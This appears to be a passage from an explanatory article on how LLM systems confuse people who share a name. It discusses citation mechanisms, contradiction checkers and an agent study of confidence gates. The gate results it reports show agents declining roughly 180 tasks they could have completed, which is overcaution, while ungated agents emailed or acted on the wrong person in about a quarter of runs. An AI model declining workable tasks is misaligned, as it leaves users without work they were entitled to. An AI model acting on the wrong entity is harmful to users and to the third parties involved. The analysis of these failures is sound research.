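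A citation might suggest that the model has already done this comparison. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They asked it factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and supplied either a document with the answer or an unrelated one. They then patched activations between the two runs.

Early in the process, the model matched "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document. The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those that affected the citation most. The model's citations therefore seem to depend largely on whether the document and the question mention the same entity, and less on where the answer came from.

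That would be a poor safeguard against a namesake. The model might cite the snippet about the fine simply because the name "Anna Berg" appears in both the snippet and the question. This is an inference, since van Dort and Heuss didn't test two entities with the same name. They also studied only one small model and located the mechanism using one document at a time. When they amplified the same components on questions that required several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still very low.

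A separate checker can do better if it reads enough of the text. In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one to label each source sentence as supporting a sentence in the answer, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. For contradictions, it scored 89.2 out of 100 when it read the whole answer and all the sources together, while an otherwise identical version that read one pair of sentences at a time scored 70.0. An entity check should need the same context, because an article may mention someone's occupation in its first paragraph and the fine in its fifth.

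However, *ETRACER* does not check whether a source is about the right entity. A sentence about the developer's fine would seem to support a sentence about the cardiologist's fine if both used only the shared name. The researchers also wrote all but 94 of the 3,340 contradictions in their data, so naturally occurring ones may be harder to detect.

Readers can't be relied on to make the comparison either. In a study with 30 people, Chu and colleagues found that participants noticed 27.9% of contradictions when citations pointed to whole documents, and 51.9% when the system showed them the supporting and contradicting sentences. Participants therefore missed almost half of the contradictions even when these were on the screen, and with the Oslo snippet the screen shows no contradiction for readers to notice.

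### Declining to join uncertain cases

Asking has the clearest trial of the four remedies. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested models that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending an email or moving a meeting. A model told to email Alex can easily choose the right tool but send the message to the wrong Alex.

They built 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Five models tried each task with six methods, so each method had 300 runs. Four of the methods made the model act. The other two added a gate, which let the model act only if it had identified the entity well enough. If s is the score of the best candidate and s₂ is the score of the runner-up, the gate's rule is:

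s > τ and s − s₂ > δ

The first condition rules out weak matches, and the second rules out near ties. If either fails, the system should ask a specific question, such as whether the user means Alex Chen on the launch team or Alex Kumar in customer success. This resembles record linkage, where clerks review the uncertain pairs.

| Method | Completed correctly | Acted on the wrong entity | Asked or declined |
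|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act after retrieving a list of candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act with only the tools that fit the current state | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Act with only the tools relevant to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate that also records its evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

The models chose the right tool every time, so a test of tool choice alone would have shown no errors. Giving them a list of candidates didn't help, which suggests that they chose wrongly because they judged identity poorly, not because they lacked names to choose from.

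In 300 runs, the gate prevented all 78 wrong actions, but it also prevented 127 correct ones. The gate that also recorded its evidence prevented 144 correct actions.

Asking was right for some of the declined tasks, because the request fitted several entities equally well. But the published rates imply that only five of the 60 tasks were like that, which makes 25 runs, and the confidence gate asked or declined in 205. In about 180 runs, then, it declined a task whose right answer the model could in principle have worked out. The paper reports that neither gate asked unnecessarily, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible candidate.

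The error rate without a gate is also partly due to the test's design. Any action counted as wrong on the five truly ambiguous tasks, yet the researchers had told the ungated models to act. Those tasks account for 25 of the 78 errors made by acting directly. Another 40 seem to come from eight tasks that depended on a date, such as picking the right launch event from a calendar. All five models failed these tasks every time, so the requests may have been less clear than their author thought. For requests that involved shared names, the error rate was 20%.

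The confidence gate acted 95 times without an error, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or somewhat more because the same tasks recur across models. Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the gate by instructing the model, without a calibrated score, and tested only single actions with tidy records. They describe their figures as diagnostic, not as estimates of how often deployed agents make such mistakes. A looser gate might keep most of the safety and complete far more tasks, but they didn't report results for different values of τ and δ.

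### What to do about the fine

For the Oslo profile, asking the user which Anna Berg they mean would achieve little, because they have already specified the cardiologist and probably don't know who paid the fine. It is unclear which Anna Berg the snippet describes, so the system has to decide by itself whether to add it to the profile.

The decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the snippet is about the cardiologist, C the harm of a false statement and L the loss from leaving out a true one. Including the fine has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pL. Including it is therefore better only if:

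p > C/(C + L)

If a false accusation is 20 times as harmful as an omission, p has to exceed 95% to justify including the fine. The earlier calculation gave 68%, or about 30% if the search favoured pages about Oslo, so the fine should be left out. A probability of 68% would be enough only if a false statement were no more than about twice as harmful as an omission, which might be reasonable for a fact such as a conference talk.

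The system could instead report that an Anna Berg in Oslo paid a fine and that the source doesn't establish which one. That is accurate, but in a profile of the cardiologist many readers would still connect the fine with her. Opening the article is better, because its first paragraph makes clear which Anna Berg paid, so the system doesn't have to ask anyone.

None of this would prevent the mistake about Bergen. The snippet about Lind's move mentions "Dr Berg", so a gate would correctly identify her as the cardiologist and let the snippet through. The model could still write that she moved, rather than Lind.
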